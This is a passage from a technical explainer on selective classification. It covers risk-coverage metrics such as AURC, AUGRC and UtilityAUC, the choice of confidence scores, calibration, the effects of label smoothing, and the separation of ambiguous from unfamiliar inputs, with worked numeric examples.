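AURC and AUGRC give low-confidence errors almost the same weight. But in AURC, an error among the most confident thousandth of predictions counts ten times as much as one in the middle of the confidence ranking, while in AUGRC it counts only twice as much.

Suppose a classifier is right on eight cases out of ten. One score ranks the two errors first and last, while a second ranks them fifth and sixth. Both scores have an AUROC of 0.5 and the same AUGRC, but the AURC is about 0.30 for the first score and 0.15 for the second. The second score is better for someone who wants to answer four cases, because none of those answers would be wrong, but the first is better for someone who wants to answer nine, because it lets through one error instead of two. Traub and colleagues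 give an example of 20 predictions in which AURC improves although both accuracy and AUROC get worse.

AUGRC stands for the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. Generalized risk is the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong, so the denominator includes the rejected cases. With bands A and B accepted, it is 21/1,000, or 2.1%, compared with a selective risk of 3.0%. AUGRC averages the generalized risk over all coverages. When every error counts as 1, it depends only on accuracy (acc) and the AUROC for detecting errors:

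AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)²/2.

For the invented classifier, the AUGRC is 0.151 × 0.886 × 0.114 + 0.114²/2, or about 0.022. This means that, averaged over all coverages, the classifier lets through about 22 errors per 1,000 cases. With random confidence scores it would let through 57, and with perfectly ordered scores 6.5. In the earlier comparison, the classifier with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.8 does better, with an AUGRC of 0.011 against 0.104 for the one with 60% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.9.

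AUGRC is half the probability that, of two cases drawn at random, either both are errors or only one is and it has the higher confidence. (Traub and colleagues leave out the half.) AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same.

To test whether the choice of measure matters in practice, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets by each measure. The top three differed between measures on five of the six datasets. They repeated the ranking on 500 bootstrap samples, which are new test sets drawn at random with replacement from the original. The order under each measure was largely stable, so the random selection of test images is unlikely to explain the differences.

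They compared two scores on CIFAR-10. One came from a training method called Deep Gamblers, and the other measured the uncertainty in predictions averaged over several randomised runs of a network. The Deep Gamblers system had higher accuracy and better ranking quality. AURC nevertheless ranked it eighth of 13 and the other system fifth, while AUGRC ranked Deep Gamblers third and the other seventh. Only four of the 446 errors fell among roughly the most confident 27% of images, but they produced sharp peaks in the selective risk. For both scores, many of the images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or had the wrong label, so AURC may heavily penalise a classifier for predictions that are actually correct.

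This is a good reason to distrust AURC on benchmarks with doubtful labels. The case against AURC is weaker where the labels are reliable, since no practical threshold catches a highly confident error and a user might reasonably want it to count heavily. The differences between scores can also be small. On CIFAR-10, AUGRC ranged from about 4.1 to 5.6 accepted errors per 1,000 images, so a change of several places in the ranking may matter little to a user.

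### What AUGRC cannot show

AUGRC averages over every coverage from 0% to 100%, including many that a given user would never choose. In the running example, more than half of its value comes from coverages above 85%, where the classifier starts to accept bands D and E. A hospital with c at 0.2 would reject both bands, so how the score ranks cases within them doesn't matter to the hospital. An office that can review at most 300 cases in 1,000 cannot use coverages below 70%. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC that averages over only the relevant range.

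A method with a better average can still do worse at the chosen threshold. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a method that does best at coverages of 50% to 70% but falls behind at 80%. Its area under the curve is good, but it is the wrong choice for a system that will run at 80% coverage. The paper reports this pattern in one of its own experiments, which measured the risk of missing a critical class.

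*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) proves that a measure calculated only from the ranked sequence of right and wrong answers cannot reflect differences in what the errors cost. In the earlier scan example, a missed tumour costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1. Suppose two systems give the same answers to 1,000 scans, including one missed tumour and one false alarm. The first system ranks the false alarm 300th and the missed tumour 900th, and the second ranks them the opposite way round. At 70% coverage, the first accepts an error that costs 1 and the second accepts an error that costs 10. Both have the same sequence of right and wrong answers, so they have the same accuracy, AURC, E-AURC and AUROC, and also the same AUGRC if every error counts as 1. The paper also proves that AURC can rank two systems in the opposite order to a measure that includes costs.

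AUGRC can partly avoid this problem because it allows a different penalty for each error. Lei and colleagues acknowledge this but note that someone must first estimate the penalties. They add that AUGRC assigns no value to rejected cases, so it cannot distinguish a needless refusal from a refusal to answer a question that has no proper answer. Their measure, UtilityAUC, sets a separate error penalty for each question, rewards appropriate refusals and penalizes needless ones.

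They used it to compare 20 language models on 15,000 questions, half of which called for a refusal. Qwen3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 each answered 60% to 61% of the answerable questions correctly, but their UtilityAUC was 0.757, 0.820 and 0.748. Penalties for errors may explain some of this difference, but the models also correctly refused different shares of the questions that called for a refusal (88%, 90% and 82%). The comparison therefore shows that accuracy on answerable questions is not enough to evaluate a model, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in UtilityAUC comes from penalties for errors.

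The costs of errors are also uncertain. Lei and colleagues had language models judge which of four questions would have the most and least serious consequences if answered wrongly, and turned these judgments into a scale. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.71 with one from 25 human annotators. The two orders agree reasonably well about which errors are worse, but a rank correlation does not measure how much worse they are. A hospital that knows the costs of its own errors can do better by calculating the total cost at its chosen threshold.

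### What to report

The full risk-coverage curve is the most useful result to publish, because readers with different costs or staff can find the point on it that suits them. For a system that will be used, a report should also give the coverage, the selective risk and the number of errors of each important kind at the chosen threshold. The area under the curve is most useful as a supplement when comparing many scores.

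Recent papers report several measures. *ShiftGuard* reports the AUROC for detecting errors, the AURC, and the selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both AURC and AUGRC. It also does not count images passed to a radiologist as correctly classified. Counting them as correct would assume that the radiologist never makes a mistake.

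Each figure needs a confidence interval. With bands A and B accepted, the invented classifier has a selective risk of 3.0%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 2.0% to 4.5%. With only band A accepted, the risk is 1.0%, with an interval of about 0.4% to 2.3%. These intervals assume that nobody used the same 1,000 cases to choose the threshold. Intervals for separate groups of patients or users will be wider because each group contains fewer cases.

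The usual way to get an interval for an area such as AURC is the bootstrap, which recalculates the area on a few hundred resampled test sets and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. *Not Just How Much, But Where* uses 200 such samples. When comparing two scores, it is better to evaluate both on each sample and report an interval for the difference, since a sample with unusually hard cases tends to make both look worse.

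Resampling does not remove the bias in AURC estimates from small test sets. Zhou and colleagues show that the usual estimate is generally biased but approaches the true value as the test set grows. Their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to √(ln n / n), where n is the number of test cases, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 cases reduces the bound by a factor of about 2.7.

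## Choosing a confidence score

Most of the usual confidence scores are simple functions of the class probabilities, but they do not always reject the same cases.

### The usual scores

Suppose a network that reads printed digits gives a mark a probability of 0.60 for "four", 0.39 for "nine" and 0.01 for "seven". The largest class probability is 0.60. The margin is the gap between the top two probabilities, here 0.21. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the classes. *TCPα* (2026), a paper on confidence scores for music classifiers, gives the formula

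H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of class k. For this mark, H is 0.72. It would be 0 if one class had all the probability and about 1.10 if the three classes were equally likely. Entropy is an uncertainty score, so the classifier rejects when it is high.

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starts, which changes the probabilities themselves. Suppose two more networks process the same mark and output probabilities of (0.35, 0.60, 0.05) and (0.55, 0.36, 0.09). One of the three networks would classify the mark as a nine, and the averages are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Gillis and Trappenberg separate the method that produces the probabilities from the measure that summarises them, so an ensemble can use any of the three scores above.

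The original probabilities for the mark come from *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026), which compares them with those of a second input.

| Prediction | Probabilities | Largest probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mark, one network | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Second mark, one network | 0.55, 0.23, 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| First mark, three networks averaged | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

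With one network, the largest probability and entropy both rank the first mark as more certain, but the margin ranks the second higher. If the probabilities are right, the margin's ranking is wrong, since the first mark has a 40% chance of error and the second 45%. When all errors are equally serious, margin and entropy can beat the largest probability only because the probabilities used in practice are estimates.

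With two classes, the choice between these three scores makes no difference. If the larger probability is p, then as p rises, the margin, 2p − 1, rises and the entropy falls. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), a study of pretrained models that match images with text, notes that all three scores rank the images identically on a dataset with two classes of birds.

The largest probability, margin and entropy take almost no extra computation, because the network has already computed the probabilities. An ensemble of five networks needs five training runs, and five passes for every input. Gillis and Trappenberg rate such ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty estimates, but also among the most computationally demanding methods. Monte Carlo dropout trains only one network and runs it several times with different units switched off at random. Snapshot ensembles keep several versions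 of a network from a single training run. Both save training time, but each prediction still takes several passes. Another type of score measures whether the output changes when the image is slightly altered. The version in *The Margin Knows the Background* uses four altered copies of each image, which takes four extra passes through the image encoder.

### Why order and calibration both matter

A threshold chosen to reach a target coverage depends only on the order of the scores, while Chow's rule also uses their values. The table shows the difference with four invented predictions from an overconfident classifier. The recalibrated values are each prediction's true probability of being correct, and the binned values average these in pairs.

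| Prediction | Raw confidence | Recalibrated | Binned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The recalibration keeps the predictions in the same order, so the raw and recalibrated scores lead to the same accepted predictions at any coverage, such as predictions 1 and 2 at 50%. But it changes the decisions under Chow's rule. With c at 0.2, the threshold is 0.80, so the rule accepts predictions 1 and 2 using the raw scores but only prediction 1 using the recalibrated scores. Rejecting prediction 2 is better, because accepting it has an expected loss of 0.26 and rejecting it has a loss of 0.20.

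Chow's rule can fail even when the confidence scores rank every correct prediction above every wrong one. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* describes a stock-market classifier that is right only 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. A threshold of 0.5 would remove every error. But with c at 0.2, Chow's rule would reject every prediction, because no confidence reaches 0.80.

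Histogram binning, a common way to recalibrate, replaces all the confidences in a given range with a single value. In the table, predictions 1 and 2 both become 0.82, so a system with 25% coverage would have to choose between them at random. Binning can also make Chow's rule wrongly accept a prediction, as it does here with prediction 2. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for classifiers that abstain.

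Temperature scaling, the most widely used recalibration method, divides the network's raw outputs (its logits) by one number T before the softmax. A value above 1 lowers every confidence. With two classes, scaling doesn't change how predictions rank by confidence, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. The ranking can change with three or more classes, because confidence then depends on the gaps between the largest logit and all the others.

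Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At temperature T = 1, the confidences are 0.576 and 0.512. At T = 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input now ranks higher. The first input has two classes with logits one unit below the top, and a higher temperature raises the probability of both. The second input's runner-up is already almost as probable as its top class, so the gap between them can narrow only slightly.

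Rabanser and Papernot expect few such swaps, because two inputs change places only at isolated temperatures and only if their logits follow particular patterns. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because inputs that change places at one temperature can stay swapped at others. The inputs in the example change places at a temperature of about 1.7 and stay swapped at every higher temperature. Experiments are needed to find out how often swaps happen and whether they help.

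### Calibration and ranking on CIFAR-100

Rabanser and Papernot compared four confidence scores on CIFAR-100, using a small convolutional network and two larger ones, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50. The baseline was the network's largest class probability, and the second was that probability after temperature scaling. The third came from self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training, and the fourth came from an ensemble of five networks.

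The table gives two measures for each score, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. E-AURC is the excess area above the perfect-ordering curve. The full figures are in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment.

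| Score | Small network: ECE | E-AURC | ResNet-18: ECE | E-AURC | WideResNet-50: ECE | E-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.142 | 0.086 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.066 | 0.031 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

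On the small network, temperature scaling removed about 94% of the calibration error but barely changed E-AURC. The ensemble reduced E-AURC by 24% on the small network, 21% on ResNet-18 and 16% on WideResNet-50. Rabanser and Papernot found the same pattern in a 4-billion-parameter language model answering multiple-choice questions. Temperature scaling improved only the model's calibration, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies also improved the ranking.

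Ensembles usually make fewer errors, and E-AURC is sensitive to accuracy, so the ensemble's gain may not come entirely from better ranking. The gain is still useful to someone who wants fewer accepted errors, but it is weaker evidence that the confidence score itself is better.

The result for temperature scaling also conflicts with an earlier one. In 2023, Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling consistently improved the AUROC for detecting errors, often by a large amount, in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. One possible explanation is that temperature scaling can change the ranking of predictions by confidence more when there are more classes. Testing it takes little compute, so it is worth checking its effect on both ranking and calibration for each new classifier.

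### How label smoothing harms rejection

How a network is trained can also spoil the order of its confidences. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others during training. With three classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target (1, 0, 0) becomes about (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). Label smoothing often improves accuracy slightly, and many standard training recipes for ImageNet include it.

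Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained two kinds of network on ImageNet and a third on Cityscapes, where the task is to label every pixel of a street scene. Within each kind, they varied only the strength of the smoothing. Smoothing sometimes reduced errors at full coverage, but it increased selective risk at lower coverage, and stronger smoothing increased it more. With a permitted error rate of 1% on ImageNet, the networks trained with smoothing had to abstain on almost every image. In one street scene, a network trained with smoothing labelled part of a pavement as road with high confidence, while a network trained without it made the same mistake with much lower confidence.

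This is surprising at first, because smoothing lowers the highest target probability of every example by the same amount. If a network learned these targets perfectly, the order of its confidences would not change. But networks fit some inputs better than others, and smoothing affects right and wrong predictions differently. When the network's top class is correct, smoothing lowers the target for that class from 1 to 0.933. When the top class is wrong, it raises the target from 0 to 0.033. Training therefore pushes confidence down on correct predictions and slightly up on wrong ones. More generally, with smoothing strength α and K classes, the extra downward push on the top logit is

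α × (1 − 1/K − probability of error),

so it is strongest for the predictions that most deserve high confidence.

Xia and colleagues found that normalising the logits largely repaired the damage from label smoothing without retraining. The method, which they credit to Cattelan and Silva, rescales each input's logits by their overall size. This lowers confidence more when the top logit is large, which counteracts the uneven effect of smoothing. Anyone who downloads a pretrained classifier should therefore check whether it was trained with label smoothing. The published description may not mention it, so normalised logits are worth testing in any case.

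### Comparisons of pretrained image models

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger and colleagues pointed out that four fields were studying how to detect a classifier's failures, each with its own measures and baselines. In the paper's large comparison, the largest class probability was often hard to beat as a confidence score.

Galil and colleagues compared 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers rather than many confidence scores. Distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs, improved both ranking and calibration more than the other training methods they examined. Some vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, did best. One reached 99% accuracy at 47% coverage, while EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, could not reach 95% at any coverage. The best model for ranking was not always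 the best calibrated. In one family of networks, larger models ranked their errors better but were less well calibrated, and in another family the opposite was true.

Xia and colleagues found that many of the models that ranked their errors poorly had been trained with label smoothing. Some of the apparent differences between architectures in these results may therefore come from their training recipes.

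More recent comparisons still favour the largest probability as a starting point. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested it against 18 existing alternatives and a new score of their own. They used five main networks trained on ImageNet and 77 altered test sets for each, including blurred photographs, drawings and photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers. On the three networks for which they give full averages, only one of the 18 existing alternatives had a lower E-AURC than the largest probability, and it did so on only two of them. Many of the others were designed for a different task, detecting unfamiliar images. On one transformer, a score based on distance to the nearest training images had an AUROC of 0.49 for detecting errors, no better than chance.

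Shin and Kim's own score, CANARY, combines the largest probability with a measure of how typical the image is of its predicted class. It measures typicality by removing the main directions of variation from the network's internal features, then calculating the distance to training images from that class. The averages over the altered test sets were as follows.

| Network | E-AURC, largest probability | E-AURC, CANARY | Reduction |
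|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0582 | 0.0578 | 0.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.0614 | 0.0569 | 7% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.0875 | 0.0780 | 11% |

CANARY matched or improved on the largest probability in 382 of 385 tests. It requires no retraining, stores about 0.6 GB of features for ViT-B/16, and takes roughly 50 microseconds per image on a consumer graphics card. It helped most when the largest probability ranked errors poorly on ordinary validation images, so a team can estimate the likely benefit before adopting it. The tests did not include ensembles, so they do not show whether CANARY could replace one.

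*The Margin Knows the Background* also tested a new score based on stability across contexts, but reports that it did not help. Among scores that take little compute, the best one is harder to predict. Kuboyama compared the largest probability, entropy and margin on ten combinations of pretrained networks and CIFAR datasets. Each score performed best at least once in the first four combinations.

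### A procedure for choosing a score

The largest class probability is the sensible starting point when all errors are equally serious. A team should measure the selective risk of this score at the planned coverage, using labelled cases like those expected in use. It can then test entropy, the margin, temperature scaling and normalised logits on the same cases with almost no extra computing. A score that needs more computing is worth adopting only if it beats the best of these on held-out data by enough to justify the difference.

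The invented classifier makes 21 errors when it accepts 700 of 1,000 cases. Suppose an ensemble of five would make 16 errors at the same coverage. If an error costs £50, the ensemble saves £250 per 1,000 cases, before the cost of running five networks instead of one. The ensemble may be worth that extra cost for medical scans but not for sorting photographs.

The reduction in errors may also be due to chance. If the ensemble avoids 12 of the original errors but makes 7 new ones, the difference is 5, with a standard error of about √(12 + 7), or 4.4. A test set of 1,000 cases is therefore too small to show whether the improvement is real. Kuboyama's results suggest that identifying the best score can take many labels. Guaranteeing which of the three low-compute scores had the lowest AUGRC on a set of 10,000 images took between 68% and 91% of the labels. Accepting any score within 0.0005 of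 the best still took between 50% and 67%. These percentages are high because the guarantee must hold whatever the unread labels turn out to be. An ordinary confidence interval would need fewer labels. If the difference remains unclear, the score that needs less compute is the better choice.

More elaborate scores can also do worse. In another experiment, Kuboyama compared the largest probability with a separate model trained to predict the classifier's errors. The largest probability did better in 35 of 54 comparisons across nine tabular datasets, the trained model did better in 17, and two were ties. The trained model was worth testing but would have been a poor default.

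Calibration comes after the choice of score, and a team that sets its threshold by coverage can skip it. A team that uses Chow's rule needs the score to give the probability of being right. If the score is the largest class probability, temperature scaling may be enough. A margin or an entropy is not a probability, so the team must fit a smooth curve that maps the score to observed accuracy. It should fit that curve on different cases from those it uses to report the final selective risk.

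## Telling ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones

A threshold on the largest class probability can accept an unfamiliar input, such as a child's scan when all the training data came from adults. The margin and entropy have the same weakness because they depend on the same probabilities.

### Why an unfamiliar input can get a confident answer

For example, a binary classifier might use one measurement, x, and have a gap of 2x between its two logits. Its training data lie between −2 and 2, and its decision boundary is at 0. Its confidence is 0.73 at x = 0.5 and 0.98 at x = 2. At x = 10, the gap is 20 and the confidence is above 0.99999999. No training example lies near x = 10, so this confidence comes from extending a line that fits well between −2 and 2.

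Many deep networks have the same problem. Their most common unit, the ReLU, outputs either zero or its input unchanged, so the network computes a function made of linear pieces. Far from the training data, the logits usually keep growing along the outermost piece. Gillis and Trappenberg list a Bayesian treatment of the network's last layer as one fix for this overconfidence.

A stricter threshold doesn't help, because it would reject every familiar input before rejecting the unfamiliar one at x = 10. Temperature scaling doesn't help either, because with two classes it leaves the order of confidences unchanged.

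*Conditional Variational Capsule Network for Open Set Recognition* (2021) notes that an ordinary classifier has to assign a known label even to an input from an unknown category. Open set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from known categories while detecting those from unknown ones.

### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

An ensemble provides more information than a single network, because its members can disagree. Barandas and colleagues describe a widely used way to measure this, which splits the ensemble's entropy into two parts:

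entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement.

The average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty. The disagreement term is formally called the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. The table applies the formula to two pairs of models, using base-2 logarithms, so a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit.

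| Model 1 | Model 2 | Averaged prediction | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Total uncertainty is the same for both pairs of models. The first two models both spread their probability across the answers, indicating an ambiguous input, while the second two each put nearly all of it on a different answer.

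A score that uses only the averaged probabilities cannot tell these pairs apart. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) cites a proof that no function of the predicted class probabilities can distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

The decomposition has two weaknesses. First, a high value for one part limits the other, as de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. With two classes the total cannot exceed 1 bit, so an average entropy of 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for disagreement, however little data the models had. Second, the models can all make the same mistake. If every model extends the same line to the child's scan and predicts 99/1, both parts are close to zero.

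### Variation ratios and density scores

Barandas and colleagues therefore divide epistemic uncertainty into model uncertainty, which concerns how well the model fits the available data, and knowledge uncertainty, which concerns regions with little or no data.

Bootstrap retraining measures model uncertainty by training one model on each of many resampled versions of the training data. The variation ratio is the share of these models that do not predict the most common label. If 12 of 20 models classify a mark as a four and 8 as a nine, the variation ratio is 8/20, or 0.4.

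Barandas and colleagues chose this measure because it is more sensitive to a changed label than the entropy-based disagreement is. In the previous section's example, one of the three networks that classified digits predicted a different label, so the variation ratio is 0.33. But disagreement accounts for only about 0.04 of their total entropy of 0.86 (in natural-logarithm units). The variation ratio does not reflect differences that leave the label unchanged. For example, it is zero for two models that predict 99/1 and 51/49.

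For knowledge uncertainty they use a density score, which measures how common inputs like this one were in training. Their version is Knowledge Uncertainty Estimation (KUE), from Pires, Barandas and colleagues, in *Towards Knowledge Uncertainty Estimation for Open Set Recognition*. For each feature, it takes the density of training values near the input's value, within the predicted class, and scales it so that the highest density in training is 1. With P features and scaled densities d₁ to d_P, the score is

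KUE = 1 − (d₁ × d₂ × … × d_P)^(1/P).

If three features have scaled densities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01, KUE is about 0.81. If any density is zero, KUE is 1. Because the formula treats each feature separately, it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. For example, a height of 190 cm and a weight of 45 kg may each be common in the training data, but hardly any patient has both.

Barandas and colleagues mapped the three scores on a synthetic dataset with two features. Class A formed one large cluster, while class B formed a large cluster and a much smaller one. The average entropy was highest where the two large clusters overlapped. The variation ratio was high around the small cluster, where a slightly different training sample could change the predicted label. KUE was high wherever there were no data.

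Even a perfect estimate of the training density is not enough to detect outliers as well as possible. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best outlier detector ranks inputs by the density of outliers divided by the density of training inputs. An input that is rare in the training data is therefore not necessarily likely to be an outlier, and the best ranking depends on what the outliers look like, which a developer seldom knows in advance.

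### A rule with three thresholds

Barandas and colleagues reject an input if its average entropy, variation ratio or KUE exceeds the threshold for that score. They set each threshold differently.

For ambiguity, they choose the threshold that maximises

errors rejected − b/(1 − b) × correct predictions rejected,

where b is a rejection cost. Rejecting a group of cases raises this quantity only if the group's error rate exceeds b, so b plays the same role as c in Chow's rule. They set b to 0.5, which makes the multiplier 1. The threshold then rejects a group for ambiguity only if its errors outnumber its correct predictions. The table applies the formula to the invented classifier.

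| Bands rejected | Errors rejected | Correct predictions rejected | Value at b = 0.5 | Value at b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 24 | 26 | −2 | 17.5 |
| D and E | 60 | 90 | −30 | 37.5 |
| C to E | 93 | 207 | −114 | 41.3 |
| B to E | 109 | 391 | −282 | 11.3 |

At b = 0.5, it is best to reject nothing, even in band E, where the classifier is wrong 48% of the time. The same would be true of any calibrated binary classifier, so at this value of b the threshold can have an effect only when there are more than two classes. At b = 0.2, it is best to reject bands C, D and E, as under Chow's rule.

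The threshold for model uncertainty is zero, so a single retrained model that gives a different label is enough to reject the input. The chance of rejection therefore depends heavily on the number of retrained models. If each has a 1% chance of giving a different label, the chance of rejection is 18% with 20 models and 63% with 100.

The threshold for knowledge uncertainty is the 95th percentile of KUE on the training data. If new inputs resemble the training data, about 5% of familiar inputs will exceed it, whether or not the classifier is right about them. The invented classifier would therefore reject about 50 of the 1,000 cases. If those cases had the average error rate of 11.4%, rejecting them would avoid about six errors, fewer than the 10 needed to justify 50 abstentions at c = 0.2. The threshold is useful only if unusual cases have a much higher error rate or if enough real outliers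 arrive.

The three thresholds therefore imply different rejection costs. The rule can accept an ambiguous prediction that is wrong 45% of the time but reject one on which 19 of 20 models agree. Barandas and colleagues did not try to find the best thresholds and acknowledge that a separate threshold for each source may not suit every problem. A team with labelled cases could make the rule more consistent by checking the error rate on the cases that only one score rejects. If it is below c, that score's threshold is too strict.

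### Whether the two sources can be separated

Separate scores can explain a rejection only if each responds to its own source of uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues compare an unfamiliar object in clear view with an object that is hidden from the camera. A person may recognise the unfamiliar object, but the hidden one needs a new picture. A system that confuses the two sources will recommend the wrong remedy, such as taking a new picture of an object that was already clearly visible.

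Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the two kinds of uncertainty cannot be separated exactly, partly because researchers define them in conflicting ways. They consider a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one certain of "yes" and one certain of "no". Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models that still fit the data. If it means distance from the training data, its level can't be determined from this example.

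Some experiments have found that estimates of ambiguity and unfamiliarity are almost perfectly correlated. The main evidence comes from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024). On ImageNet, the two estimates from the entropy decomposition had rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 for all 12 methods that could be tested this way. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12.

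Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images can also be rare in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45 on ImageNet. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between a score based on distance from the training data and one based on an ordinary network's class probabilities. The high correlations on ImageNet are therefore partly caused by the decomposition.

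The evidence from CIFAR-10 is weaker. Paplhám and colleagues used a version of its test set with about 50 human labels per image. They treated the spread of these labels as each image's true ambiguity, and the network's error beyond that as its true epistemic uncertainty. The two had a correlation of 0.87, so even perfect estimates of them would be highly correlated.

Removing the cases with the highest total uncertainty narrows the range of both the ambiguity and unfamiliarity estimates, which tends to lower their correlation even if the model separates the two no better. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.91 for one model, and the correlations fell as the researchers removed the most uncertain cases. The paper interprets this fall as a sign that the models had learned to distinguish the two sources of uncertainty, but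 the narrower range could also have caused it.

De Jong and colleagues used a more direct test, changing one source of uncertainty at a time and checking whether the estimate of the other stayed the same. Training on less data should raise only the epistemic estimate, and shuffling some of the training labels should raise only the aleatoric one. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate passed, as its correlation with the effect of shuffling labels was only 0.015, but the aleatoric estimate failed, as its correlation with the effect of changing the amount of data was 0.947.

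In networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, both estimates failed the test, with correlations above 0.9. This matters because many teams start from a pretrained network. The test also measures only averages over a dataset, so an estimate that passes can still give the wrong explanation for an individual input.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, compared uncertainty estimates with known correct values. They took real inputs from 13 tabular datasets and generated artificial outcomes from random functions with known noise. They could then calculate which functions remained plausible given the training data, and so how large each kind of uncertainty should be. The models predicted numbers instead of classes, so the results are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

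Across 17 methods, the average rank correlation with the true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric estimates and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic ones. The two best methods, SNGP-Het and VLGP, use Gaussian processes, which account for an input's distance from the training data. Most methods were better at estimating the spread of plausible functions than the model's expected extra error, because they missed systematic errors in its predictions.

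Wizgall and colleagues also compared the correlation between each method's two uncertainty estimates with the correlation between the true quantities. For an ordinary neural-network ensemble, the estimates had a correlation of 0.36, which was 0.10 above the true correlation if epistemic uncertainty means expected extra error, and 0.07 below it if it means the spread of plausible functions. They conclude that, under the second definition, the estimates are less entangled than earlier work suggested. But the results varied widely, and one boosted-tree method's estimates had a correlation of 1.00.

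Another of their experiments shows why detecting outliers is a poor test of epistemic uncertainty. They trained the methods on white wines and used the epistemic estimates to detect red ones. On all the wines, distance from the training data alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. They then selected red and white wines at matching distances, which differed mainly in their combinations of features. VLGP fell from 0.98 to 0.53, close to chance, and the best method, a neural-network ensemble, reached 0.67. A classifier trained to separate the two groups reached 0.95, so their features still distinguished them.

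Density scores that use a neural network's internal features can also fail when the network gives an unfamiliar input almost the same features as a familiar one, a problem called feature collapse. Spectral normalisation reduces feature collapse by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input. For the four methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features, it raised the correlation between their estimates and the true expected extra error by 0.10 to 0.11.

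A system doesn't need to separate the two sources of uncertainty to decide whether to abstain. When every error has a loss of 1, the probability of error used in Chow's rule is already the sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic parts, as Paplhám and colleagues define them. A team that wants to choose a remedy based on the source of uncertainty should check whether the remedy works on a sample of rejected cases.

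Kirchhof and colleagues likewise recommend starting from the task. They describe a system that can abstain based on either of two scores, one for distance from the training data and one for the classifier's uncertainty. Such a system can work without exactly separating ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones.

### Evaluating errors and outliers together

Researchers usually test outlier detection and error detection separately, so a classifier can do well on one test and badly on the other. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing them together on a mixture of familiar inputs and outliers. The system accepts an input only if it passes both a familiarity threshold and a confidence threshold, and any outlier it accepts counts as an error.

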